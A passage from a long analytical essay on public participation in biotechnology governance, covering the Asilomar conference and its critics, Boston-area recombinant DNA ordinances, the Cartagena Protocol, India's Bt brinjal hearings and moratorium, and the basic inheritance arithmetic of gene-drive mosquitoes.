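4. The questions they left out came back. Ecologists, farmers and consumers later fought over the release of engineered crops, patents and biodiversity.
5. Members of the public who oppose a technology usually have different ideas about how to live with it, and have not simply misunderstood the science. Better explanations will therefore not end the dispute.

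Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut conclude that a summit run by scientists, on questions scientists have chosen, would repeat the mistake made at Asilomar. They mainly criticise what they call "Asilomar-in-memory", the story scientists tell about the conference. In 2008 Berg wrote that the meeting had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". They find two assumptions in that phrase: that scientists have a right to push research to its limits, and that only a technically defined danger is a reason to stop them.

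They want later deliberations to address four themes: futures, distribution, trust and provisionality. The first theme concerns whose picture of a good life a technology serves, which they want discussed before the debate narrows to hazards. Distribution concerns who gains and who goes without. Thirty-five years after Genentech produced insulin with recombinant DNA, some Americans still could not afford it. To keep medicines affordable, many developing countries once exempted them from patents, until a 1994 trade agreement ended the exemption.

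Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut argue that if self-regulation had produced trust, nobody would have needed the measures added after Asilomar. Facing the threat of legislation, scientists added a few public members to the NIH's advisory committee, though Jasanoff and her colleagues doubt that these members affected policy. James Watson, as first director of the Human Genome Project, set aside money for ethics research, explaining that otherwise people might take him for "a closet eugenicist". Institutions working on human embryonic stem cells later had to set up new oversight committees. A defender could say that these additions show the system adapting when people complained.

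Provisionality means reopening the original questions as people gain experience of a technology. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut favour a model from a 1996 National Research Council report in which risk analysis and public discussion alternate, so that each round can change the questions for the next. They think focus groups and citizens' juries usually fall short, because the organisers fix the terms beforehand, consult people once and fail to reach the poor. People must also be able to refuse a technology. In 2011, 11 members of Germany's Ethics Council wanted a complete ban on genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and the majority of 13 would have allowed it only under tight restrictions.

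The criticism depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the hardest to establish. The excluded questions did return, but that does not show that excluding them caused the conflict. A conference in 1975 could have discussed seed patents at length without binding the companies that sold engineered crops twenty years later. Britain is a difficult case for the critics because its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included members representing the public, yet British protesters still destroyed trial crops in the 1990s. The critics could answer that those members never had the remit to ask whether anyone wanted the crops.

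### Responsibility, interests and the view from the Global South

In *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its approach to self-regulation than in any particular safety rule. In his account, scientists learned that being responsible meant governing themselves, and that doing it well would earn trust and deliver benefits. They saw themselves as having to avoid the technology's risks, but also public reaction and overregulation. In this view, sceptical citizens are a hazard to avoid. Hurlbut allows that the approach may protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but he thinks it has ended in "reactive distrust".

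Baltimore said in April 2019 that in such a fast-moving science "to make rules is probably not a good idea" (quoted in Hurlbut 2019, slides for a policy summit of gene therapists). He worried that rules would not keep up with discoveries. Yet the NIH had been able to revise the rules that grew out of Asilomar, which he had helped organise.

Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan, explains the same history through interests and power. She argues that treating genetic engineering as a technical problem suited elite researchers and industry because it made biomedical scientists the obvious people to decide. *Molecular Politics* (1994) covers the defeat of legislation in Congress in 1977 and 1978, in which biomedical research played the role of an "affected industry", and the expert meetings, including the one at Ascot, that helped defuse the controversy over hazards. Her account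 explains why scientists closed ranks, but their interest in concluding that the usual laboratory bacteria were safe does not make that conclusion false.

Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the same university, published an editorial in *Science* in January 2025. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's summary, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argues that the conference reinforced the ideas that only people with scientific expertise should guide the rules and that physical risk should be the primary concern. Countries in the Global South saw the problem differently. Civil society groups and think tanks there engaged local farmers, while some governments contested patents on modified crops and some imposed moratoriums or bans. Parthasarathy thinks Western scientists dismissed these responses and so missed what they could have learned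 about the links between technology, economics and culture. The Ford School's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025) reports that in a talk that February she listed agricultural consolidation and the privatisation of the public domain among the neglected questions.

India's experience gives her some support. According to an essay published by the Infosys Prize, an Indian research award, India has long been on the receiving end of Northern biotechnology, including modified crops and clinical trials, and the economic benefits have often gone elsewhere.

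Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut mostly want a wider public to have a say. Parthasarathy adds that governments and movements in the Global South were already governing the technology, and that scientists elsewhere should have learned from them. Her argument is therefore stronger if those governments made good rules, but some defenders of Asilomar think they made very bad ones.

### Replies to the three complaints

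The best reply to criticism of who was present is that the conference had a limited and urgent task. A moratorium was in force, and nobody had rules for ending it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the working groups' mandate included identifying possible biohazards and gathering evidence about them. That work needed specialists in plasmids and viruses, because a farmer or a philosopher could not have judged whether a weakened bacterium would survive in the gut. But it could also have used laboratory technicians, who would have been the first exposed to any hazard and knew how people behave at the bench.

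The same reply answers part of the complaint about the agenda. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the conference, organised by individual scientists, with the treaty banning biological weapons, organised by nation states. A meeting of biologists could reasonably leave disarmament to diplomats, but it is less clear who was left to deal with the ownership of engineered life.

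Defenders can also argue that a narrow agenda gave the scientists something definite to promise. The blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) analyses the final statement using speech act theory, the study of how people do things by speaking. The scientists committed themselves to work only under containment, and the NIH could turn that commitment into guidelines for a whole field. A public agency therefore had to adopt the rules before they bound anyone outside the meeting. This partly answers Kennedy, although the agency's committee adopted them in only a day.

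The rules also let work resume, and the NIH loosened them as evidence accumulated. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) contrasts outright bans with "an evolving set of rules that allowed an industry to struggle and grow". Revising the rules on laboratory hazards in this way was close to the provisional approach that Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut ask for. They object that nobody applied the same openness to the questions the conference had left out, not that containment failed.

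Some people accept this defence of the meeting but reject its model. A 2015 opinion piece, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), described a group dominated by scientists as "too self-interested and unrepresentative" for the wider issues that gene editing raises. It called for experts to clarify the issues for a more democratic process.

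The boldest defence of Asilomar rests on its results. In *Innovation and biotechnology*, an editorial in *Trends in Biotechnology*, Smyth and Pavlovich (2025) credit the experts' guidelines with a "massive explosion" in research, products and benefits, including engineered insulin. They describe the first 25 years as relatively free of "externally motivated regulations". They argue that around 2000 activists pushed governments into needless rules and bans, with the worst effects in Africa, where one person in five lacks enough food. This directly contradicts Parthasarathy, who presents similar policies as governance that others could have learned from. The editorial doesn't estimate how much of the hunger the bans caused, and poverty, war and drought cause hunger too. Critics also bring up insulin, but they cite its price.

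### Boston's companies and the rules that academics resisted

The Boston area is a useful test of the claim that self-regulation served science best, because local governments there wrote their own rules in those first 25 years. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) compares how universities and companies responded.

Harvard announced a public meeting on its P3 laboratory in a newspaper's classified advertisements, which mentioned "renovating" space but not recombinant DNA. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story and asked why such work should be done in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The council imposed a three-month moratorium, and its citizens' committee, whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, recommended restrictions beyond the NIH's. The 1977 ordinance banned P4 work. Academic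 biologists disliked the rules. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge forbade research that was legal under the NIH guidelines: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to look for bench space at MIT and elsewhere until their own laboratory was finished. The city's health commissioner was unsympathetic, writing that if safe enough organisms did not exist, this seemed "a motivation to create them".

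Companies could have gone elsewhere. They had no federal grants, so the NIH guidelines did not bind them. Biogen, whose founders included the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, first spread its laboratories across several countries so that no one government could stop its work. In 1980 it nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Its advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its vice president for finance wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while nearby towns were still uncertain. When it turned out that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, Biogen helped negotiate a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted annual permit reviews, which might have stopped it from using a building that had cost millions. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981, eight to one, with Vellucci against.

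The Genetics Institute tried towns without rules and had more trouble. Its founder, the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, said he would swallow anything his laboratory made, but this did not persuade the 200 residents who came to a meeting in neighbouring Somerville. The company gave up its planned site there, opened in Boston after another fight, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Banks had similar preferences. A laboratory could cost four times as much as an ordinary office and was hard to reuse, so banks worried that public opposition might delay or stop a project. Some asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that a company had passed the city's review. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.

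This is good evidence that the field could flourish under rules imposed by outsiders, but weaker evidence that the rules caused the growth. Biogen wanted to be near the universities anyway, and California's industry also prospered, even though its companies looked for lenient towns. One of them, Cetus, stayed in Emeryville after the town passed its own rules because it hoped nobody would enforce them. The companies' experience also doesn't prove the academics wrong, since a biologist with a grant and a deadline gains little from a predictable permit.

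The companies mostly valued certainty rather than public participation. In the 1990s the industry's association promoted a model ordinance that left approval to a town's board of health, without public hearings. Cambridge residents had forced their way into a decision in 1976, and the resulting rules became a template that helped companies elsewhere avoid a similar fight. Money had also changed minds. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci telling him privately, "I'm going to roast you", then adding that he wanted the company in the city.

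### A wider guest list with the same agenda

Cobb considers how three absentees might have changed the Asilomar meeting. Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with Watson, would probably have changed little, because he had no practical knowledge of the techniques and a horror of politics. Jerne might have endangered the agreement the meeting is remembered for by strengthening Watson and Lederberg, who disliked the idea of any declaration. Meselson could have pressed the danger of biological weapons, but the organisers dropped the plasmid group's warning about them, so another voice might not have been enough.

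The organisers had also heard the moral questions. Brandt found a letter that Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg shortly before the conference. Quade reminded Berg that Watson and others had urged the public to discuss the "moral, ethical, legal and political implications" of genetic engineering, and asked for answers.

The Cambridge citizens' committee comes closest to testing what happens when the participants change but the agenda stays the same. Most of its members were not biologists, but the council had asked them about hazards to health, and they declared the "philosophical issues" to be "beyond the scope of our charge". They reported that concern about universities losing grants or researchers was never an issue in their deliberations, and they asked for stricter safeguards than the NIH did. They did not consider who should own engineered organisms or whether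 anyone should engineer human beings. Their influence came partly from advising a council that could turn their proposals into law, which no guest at Asilomar could count on.

Biologists from Lagos, Delhi or São Paulo might have changed the containment scheme. They could have asked who would pay for low-pressure rooms and argued for relying more on weakened bacteria, which laboratories can share cheaply. But the 1975 agenda had no session in which they could have asked who would own the resulting seeds and medicines.

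The critics have since tried to change the agenda as well. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut founded the Global Observatory for Genome Editing in 2020. In *ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing* (ASU News, 2025), Hurlbut said he hoped the Observatory's summit would break with debate that is "merely reactive" to technology. In the organisers' statement, *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), Jasanoff and colleagues called for a wider range of questions and a fresh look at who receives the benefits and bears the risks. *Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure* (2025), a response to the summit, objects that inequalities of knowledge and power between countries still shape global bioethics, and calls for more attention to practical needs.

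## Genetically modified crops: the Cartagena Protocol and India's public hearings

Deliberate release means putting an engineered organism into fields or the wild on purpose. The containment rules agreed at Asilomar could not cover it, and the first NIH guidelines forbade it. The ban caused little trouble while researchers had few engineered organisms they wanted to plant.

*Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, a 2025 article by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, dates the start of commercial planting to between 1995 and 1997, when farmers in Argentina, Canada and the United States began growing engineered canola, maize, cotton and soya. Any hazard could now reach people outside laboratories, such as a neighbour whose crop might cross with the modified one, or anyone who ate the harvest. A gene that had spread to other fields would be hard to recall. Companies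 also owned the seed, so it was now hard to separate safety from price and control, which the 1975 organisers had left out.

Grain is also traded across borders, so a cargo of American maize could arrive in a country with no law on engineered organisms and nobody trained to assess them. Farmers there might then plant some of it. Governments of such countries wanted to know in advance what was being shipped to them and to be able to refuse it.

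### Who negotiated the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about moving living engineered organisms between countries. It supplements the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members decided in November 1995 to negotiate it. The talks were supposed to finish in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but collapsed. Governments adopted the text in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it came into force in 2003.

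Most countries negotiated in blocs:

- The Miami Group consisted of grain exporters: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. They wanted a narrow treaty that would not slow trade in harvested crops. The United States had not ratified the Convention, so it could not join the Protocol, but it took an active part in the talks.
- The Like-Minded Group included most developing countries. They wanted a right to be told about engineered organisms of every kind and to refuse them.
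- The European Union, whose own consumers distrusted engineered food, pressed for precaution.
- The Compromise Group, which included Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, looked for a middle course.
- Central and Eastern European countries formed a bloc of their own.

African states, which had been absent from Asilomar, put forward their own draft of the treaty. It covered harvested crops, effects on society and liability for damage. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian environmental official, spoke for them and for much of the Like-Minded Group. They won the inclusion of precaution in the articles on import decisions and a separate, though weak, article on effects on society. But the exporters kept harvested crops out of the main consent procedure, and the parties left liability to later talks, which produced a supplementary treaty in 2010.

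African governments therefore helped to set the agenda, and the treaty let every member government decide on its own imports. Each government determined whether its citizens had any say.

### How advance informed agreement works

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) sets out the steps of its main procedure, advance informed agreement. An importing country must be given the facts and consent before it receives the first shipment of an engineered organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

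1. The exporting country notifies the importing country's authority in writing, or makes the exporter do so. Its law must require the exporter's information to be accurate.
2. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. It states whether the information looks complete, and whether it will decide under its own law or under the Protocol's procedure. If it does not reply, that does not count as consent.
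3. The importing country makes sure that someone carries out a scientific risk assessment. It can require the exporter to do this, and can make whoever sent the notice pay.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, the importing country approves the import (with or without conditions), prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Days spent waiting for information do not count. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval. Missing this deadline does not count as consent either.
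5. The importing country can change its decision later if new scientific information appears. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review, and must get an answer with reasons within 90 days.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter cannot treat a ministry's failure to reply as permission. This rule matters most to poor countries whose ministries are short of staff and overworked.

This procedure, the Protocol's strongest, does not cover organisms passing through a country or going to a contained laboratory, and the Protocol leaves out most medicines for people. The largest gap is for crops shipped as food, as animal feed or for processing, which make up most of the trade in engineered crops. A government that approves such a crop at home has 15 days to tell the others through a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and importing countries then apply their own laws. A developing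 country with no such law can declare that it will decide after a risk assessment, within 270 days. Here too, failing to announce a decision does not count as consent, but it does not count as refusal either.

### Precaution, participation and socio-economic effects

Under Article 10 of the Cartagena Protocol, a lack of scientific certainty about how much harm an organism might do "shall not prevent" an importing country from acting to avoid that harm. A government may therefore refuse an import without proof of damage, or approve it under the same uncertainty. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, expects scientific evidence for a trade barrier. The Protocol's preamble states both that it does not change existing treaty obligations and that it is not subordinate to other agreements, which leaves a conflict between the two systems unresolved.

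Article 23 of the Cartagena Protocol requires governments to consult the public when they decide about engineered organisms, and to publish the results. They do so "in accordance with their respective laws", so a country whose law requires little consultation can probably comply by doing little.

Article 26 of the Cartagena Protocol allows governments to consider socio-economic effects, but only those that follow from an organism's impact on biological diversity, and only within their other international obligations. It specifically mentions the value of that diversity to indigenous and local communities. The article easily covers concern that modified pollen might ruin a traditional variety, but it covers concern about seed prices only if high prices, or dependence on one supplier, change what farmers grow.

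The Protocol had 173 parties by 2024, but membership is a poor guide to how much countries use these articles. Ludlow and colleagues report that some countries have put socio-economic considerations into their biosafety rules. They list ethics, consumer choice and effects on labour among the factors a country might include, which goes well beyond the wording of Article 26. They also point out that many of these factors have no accepted method of assessment and little data. In 2010, India combined precaution with public consultation, and its hearings went much further than Article 23 requires.

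### India's regulator approves an aubergine

Indian farmers spray brinjal (aubergine) heavily against its worst pest, the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the plant. The seed company Mahyco developed Bt brinjal by inserting a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so that the plant would make a protein that kills the caterpillar when it feeds. The American company Monsanto owned only 26% of Mahyco, but many Indians treated Bt brinjal as a Monsanto product.

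India's regulator was the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, a statutory body inside the environment ministry. According to a ministerial answer in Parliament, the committee concluded on 14 October 2009 that Bt brinjal was safe to release. It then passed the report to the government "for a final view" because the decision had major policy implications. This referral mattered in later arguments about who had the power to decide.

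Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, explained his handling of the case in a statement that Outlook India printed as *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*. Two days after the committee's meeting, he published the expert report behind its decision, invited comments until the end of the year and announced consultations. He also wrote to the chief ministers of the six main brinjal-growing states and asked Indian and foreign scientists for their opinions.

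### The seven hearings

Between 13 January and 6 February 2010, Ramesh chaired public meetings in seven cities. The Centre for Environment Education, which his ministry supported, ran them. Almost 8,000 people came, including farmers, scientists, seed sellers, doctors, students and housewives. Rural 21 (2010), a magazine on rural development, reports that the organisers advertised in local media and used the local language as well as Hindi and English.

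Kheti Virasat Mission's *Bt Brinjal* (2010) lists the number of speakers at each hearing. The group campaigned against the crop, so its count may be biased against it.

| City | Why the minister chose it | Farmers against | Scientists and other experts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata | West Bengal grows 30% of India's brinjal | No separate count | No separate count |
| Bhubaneswar | Orissa grows 20% | No separate count | 12 of 15 |
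| Ahmedabad | Gujarat's experience with Bt cotton | 18 of 28 | 10 of 15 |
| Nagpur | Maharashtra's experience with Bt cotton | 14 of 21 | 10 of 19 |
| Chandigarh | Farmers from Punjab and Haryana | 12 of about 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Hyderabad | Biotechnology research centre | 12 of 24 | 13 of 18 |
| Bangalore | Biotechnology research centre | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The group counted only supporters among the Nagpur farmers and the Bhubaneswar scientists, so the table treats everyone else as opposed. In Kolkata, 41 of the 56 speakers of all kinds were opposed. In Bhubaneswar, only five of about 65 spoke in favour.

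Where the group counted farmers separately, about 57% of the farmers who spoke opposed the crop, compared with about two thirds of the experts. In Bangalore, more farmers wanted it than opposed it. The table therefore does not show scientists on one side and farmers on the other. It also does not measure public opinion, because people chose to attend and about one in twenty of them, at least 364 people, spoke.

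The hearings were noisy. Pandey's *India divided over plans for GM aubergine* describes about 100 protesters outside the Bangalore hearing, some with purple faces or dressed as aubergines, chanting "BT brinjal, quit India". One activist called Ramesh a Monsanto agent. Farmers asked why the ministers of agriculture and health had stayed away.

Both sides complained about access. In Scoop's *Make Bt Brinjal consultation more representative*, Kheti Virasat Mission protested that one hearing in Chandigarh had to represent eight states with about half of India's agricultural population. The trade magazine BioSpectrum argued that the hearings gave opponents a high-profile platform, and that industry and the few scientists willing to speak up could not match their support. BioSpectrum's complaint is partly about who was better organised, but by the campaigners' own count, nine of the 19 scientists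 who spoke in Nagpur supported the crop.

### What people objected to

Much of the criticism concerned the safety tests, which the developers had done themselves. Ramesh thought this raised legitimate doubts. Brinjal belongs to a plant family that contains natural toxins, and many Indians eat it almost every day, so critics wanted long-term feeding studies. Pushpa Bhargava, a biotechnologist whom the Supreme Court had placed on the regulator's committee, said that eight essential tests were missing. An earlier expert committee had asked for several tests in 2006. A third of the second committee's members had also sat on the first, and these members dropped the demand.

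Biodiversity was a stronger concern in India than it would have been in most countries. Brinjal probably originated there, the national gene bank held 3,951 samples of it, and the plant cross-pollinates. Bt cotton had displaced other cotton seed, and over 90% of India's cotton farmers were growing it by 2010. Practitioners of traditional medicine, who use brinjal raw as well as cooked, feared that the new gene would alter its properties.

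Farmers and campaigners also asked who would own the seed. Mahyco's plants were hybrids, whose seed farmers normally buy again each season. Two public universities had developed their own Bt varieties, but one had signed an agreement with Monsanto that left doubts about who owned the plants.

Other speakers doubted that India needed the crop. Some farmers said their real problem was a glut of brinjal and low prices. Ramesh pointed to about 600,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh who had stopped using chemical pesticides without genetically modified seed. Supporters replied that Bt brinjal would cut pesticide use by 80%, and many farmers at the hearings said Bt cotton had been very profitable.

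### The moratorium and its reasons

On 9 February 2010 Ramesh imposed a moratorium. It would last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He gave six main reasons:

- Scientists did not agree.
- State governments were opposed.
- Critics had raised serious questions that nobody had answered satisfactorily.
- Public sentiment was negative.
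- Bt brinjal would be the first genetically modified vegetable introduced anywhere in the world.
- Nothing made its introduction urgent.

The fifth reason was wrong, because American farmers had grown virus-resistant engineered squash since the 1990s. The second mattered because agriculture is a state responsibility in India. The Hindu counted ten states against the crop, but their positions differed. Kerala wanted a moratorium of at least fifty years, Orissa wanted more trials and protection for small farmers, and West Bengal had only asked for time to have experts examine the report.

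The scientific opinions Ramesh cited were also mixed. M. S. Swaminathan, an architect of India's Green Revolution whose own foundation worked on engineered crops, asked for India's brinjal varieties to be collected and conserved, and for the long-term effects of eating Bt brinjal to be studied, before any release. David Andow, of the University of Minnesota, questioned whether the environmental assessment was adequate but said he could not conclude that it was wrong. Ramesh rejected a proposal for limited release with labels because he thought nobody could keep the crop separate or enforce labelling in Indian markets.

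He also promised to change "Approval" to "Appraisal" in the regulator's name, and told journalists that companies should remember "we have a right to reject it as well". According to a later answer in Parliament, the regulator decided that developers should deposit their seed stock with the national gene bank to prevent leaks during the moratorium.

### The scientists' protest and the argument over authority

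Some eminent Indian scientists had supported the crop before the decision. The biochemist G. Padmanabhan disputed several of the criticisms, though he wanted a stronger regulator to license engineered crops for fixed periods and then reassess them. The government's agricultural research council and its biotechnology department fully supported the crop.

After the decision, they and others objected to how Ramesh had made it. Sharad Pawar, the agriculture minister, had already treated the regulator's clearance as final, according to Down To Earth's *Supreme Court seeks details on steps to protect indigenous varieties*. He now wrote to the prime minister that the moratorium had confused scientists and companies about who had the authority to decide. BioSpectrum reported that almost all the scientists and lawyers it had spoken to were "bewildered" because a minister had suspended a statutory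 body's approval with no legal basis they could see. Ramesh answered that the government had a right and a duty to make the final decision when human safety was at stake. He had a good argument, because the regulator itself had referred the case, but the referral did not settle how long he could suspend an approval.

The protest continued into the autumn. The ministry had asked six national academies of science, engineering, medicine and agriculture for a joint view, and they recommended limited release. According to The Times of India's *No question of lifting moratorium on Bt Brinjal* (2010), Ramesh rejected their report in September 2010 because he thought it did not reflect the opinions of the wider scientific community. This is hard to defend on his own terms, because he had made the satisfaction of professionals a condition of release and then decided for himself which professionals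 counted. Scientists opposed to GM crops also kept up their pressure. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Scientists call for GM halt on third anniversary of brinjal moratorium* (2013) reports that scientists in the Coalition for a GM-Free India wrote to Ramesh's successor asking for the moratorium to be kept.

Nobody had defined how much evidence or public confidence would end the halt. Ramesh wanted to use the time to create an independent regulator, but the bill for it lapsed in 2014. In 2019 officials found farmers growing Bt brinjal illegally in the northern state of Haryana. Ramesh had feared something similar, recalling how illegal Bt cotton seed had reached the market.

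Thousands of people attended India's hearings, and many of them influenced the agenda. Ramesh had limited the question to one crop, yet speakers moved the discussion from toxicity to seed ownership, farm prices and traditional medicine, and several of these subjects appear in his statement. He still made the decision. The states came closest to sharing it because he relied on their opposition, but they had no formal veto.

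### Bangladesh and the Philippines

Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in October 2013, and the first farmers planted it a few months later. It used the same inserted gene that Mahyco had developed, but the Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute, a public body, had bred it into local varieties whose seed farmers could save. This removed one of the main Indian objections. Ramesh had written that if India released any Bt brinjal, public-sector varieties should come first. But the Bangladeshi government does not appear to have held anything comparable to India's hearings, so farmers could decide whether to plant the crop but had little say in whether the country should allow it.

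The best measurements also come from Bangladesh. *Potential Benefits of Bt Brinjal* (2011), a study funded by India's environment ministry, could only forecast the effects. In the 2017–18 season the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research centre in Washington, ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 Bangladeshi villages. Farmers in half of the villages received Bt brinjal, and the others grew a comparable ordinary variety. The researchers found that Bt brinjal yielded about 50% more, and that the farmers who grew it spent over a third less on pesticides and earned more from their brinjal.

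Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of farmers who chose the crop with farmers who did not. Its main limit is that one season cannot show whether the borer will become resistant. Scientific American's *How Biotech Crops Can Crash—and Still Never Fail*, an opinion article by critics of engineered crops, reports that pink bollworms in India became resistant to engineered cotton within a few years of large-scale planting, and farmers went back to heavy spraying. A review of 18 years' experience found no lasting agronomic benefit. Cotton has different pests, so this does not predict failure for brinjal, but it does show that a benefit measured in one season may not last.

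The Philippines went further, approving genetically modified aubergine as food in July 2021 and for commercial cultivation in October 2022, although Scientific American dates the cultivation approval to July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for the aubergine and for Golden Rice, which makes a precursor of vitamin A, until the agencies could show that the crops were safe and that they had met the legal requirements. The petitioners, who included MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

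The petitioners could ask judges to overrule the government, a power that no speaker at the Indian hearings had. But using it requires enough organisation to bring a lawsuit, and a farmer who wanted the new seed had no equivalent way to demand it. The ruling also came before many Filipino farmers could have grown the crop, so there was little local evidence on yields or income.

### The case that precaution costs too much

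Ludlow and colleagues argue that the Cartagena Protocol has become one of the largest barriers to useful crops, especially in countries short of food. They note that regulators had completed 4,485 risk assessments of engineered crops by the end of 2019, and that the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications in 2016 and found no credible evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. If the risks are the same, extra precaution adds expense and delay without adding protection.

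Ludlow and colleagues report that delays to engineered canola in Australia cost about A$485 million, and that farmers applied 6.5 million more kilograms of pesticide ingredients than they would have otherwise. Decisions on engineered farm animals have been delayed ten years beyond the normal ten. They also cite an estimate that the world has had only a third of the possible benefit from engineered crops. Slow and uncertain approval does the most harm to public institutes and small firms, which cannot afford it. This should worry critics of Monsanto, because an expensive process favours the largest companies.

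The link to the Protocol itself is weaker. The analysis classifies 55 countries by whether they had joined the Protocol and whether they grew engineered crops in 2019.

| | Grew engineered crops | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Protocol | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Non-parties | 5 | 1 | 6 |

About 39% of the parties grew engineered crops, compared with five of the six non-parties. Ludlow and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The influence may run the other way, because Argentina, Canada and the United States had large engineered harvests to sell before the treaty existed, which gave them a reason to stay out. Brazil and India, the second and fifth largest growers, are parties. Australia has never joined, so the Protocol cannot have caused the canola delays there. The European Union's halt on approvals of engineered products, which the World Trade Organization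 later ruled illegal, began in 1999, before governments had adopted the Protocol.

Other parties to the protocol have approved genetically modified crops under the same rules. Ludlow and colleagues mention Nigeria's engineered cowpea, Honduras's working regulatory system, and Kenya's decision in 2022 to end a ten-year ban. These cases suggest that a government's choices and capacity matter more than membership in the protocol.

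Some causes of Africa's low adoption of engineered crops would remain even under a less demanding treaty. In *Beyond the Genome*, Rock, Schnurr and colleagues (2023) report that Africa had less than 2% of the world's engineered crop area in 2019, and 0.3% without South Africa. They blame seeds that need costly inputs, projects that follow donors' priorities, and the small role of African scientists and farmers in breeding. A cheaper approval process would help a good local variety, but farmers may still have no use for a crop designed for other farms.

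### Refusal as a legitimate outcome

Ludlow and colleagues treat not growing engineered crops as a loss for a country. Defenders of the Protocol can reply that a fair procedure must allow refusal. Article 10 lists prohibition alongside approval, and people have no power over the result of a consultation that can only end in approval. Defenders can also argue that thousands of assessments may show that a crop is safe to eat without showing who should control a country's seed supply or how much of its plant diversity it should risk.

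Jasanoff (2006) supports this position with a broader argument in *Biotechnology and Empire*, that biotechnology, as governments and companies then ran it, was likely to increase the power of scientific centres over people at the periphery unless new institutions brought it under democratic control. On this view, a poor country that can only accept what richer countries have invented does not govern the technology.

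The argument justifies having the power to refuse, but not every refusal. Refusing also does harm, and the people harmed may not be those who decide. Indian brinjal growers still had to spray against the borer after 2010, which is expensive and carries health risks. If the Bangladeshi results would hold in India, the moratorium also cost them a good deal of income. Some growers would have refused the seed anyway, but the 16 farmers who spoke for it in Bangalore could not legally buy it.

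The Protocol's procedure gives some protection against careless refusals, because the importing country has to give reasons and an exporter with new evidence can demand an answer within 90 days. Ramesh gave his reasons at length and published the letters he had received, which is more than many regulators do. But the developers could not hold him to a deadline, and there was no agreed test for their crop to pass.

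## Gene-drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. Because a gene drive would spread by itself, a government would find it harder to refuse than an engineered aubergine, which spreads mainly when people plant it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria in Africa. Burkina Faso was the first African country to release genetically modified mosquitoes as a step towards that goal, although those mosquitoes carried no gene drive.

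### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent. A modern gene drive on one chromosome uses CRISPR to cut the matching chromosome from the other parent at a chosen site, in the cells that will become eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that carries the drive, so it copies the drive too. A mosquito that inherited the drive from one parent then passes it on in every egg or sperm.

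In the ideal case, mosquitoes mate at random, the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm. If *q* is the share of chromosomes without the drive, the chance that a mosquito inherits two such chromosomes is *q* × *q*. Every other mosquito has the drive and passes it to all its offspring, so the share without the drive is *q*² in the next generation and squares again in each generation after that. If the drive starts on 1% of chromosomes, *q* starts at 0.99.

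| Generation | Without the drive | With the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 7 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed its carriers would stay at about 1%. Each mosquito generation takes a few weeks, so nine generations would pass in less than a year. The gene drive would take longer to spread across a country, because mosquitoes mostly mate with others nearby.

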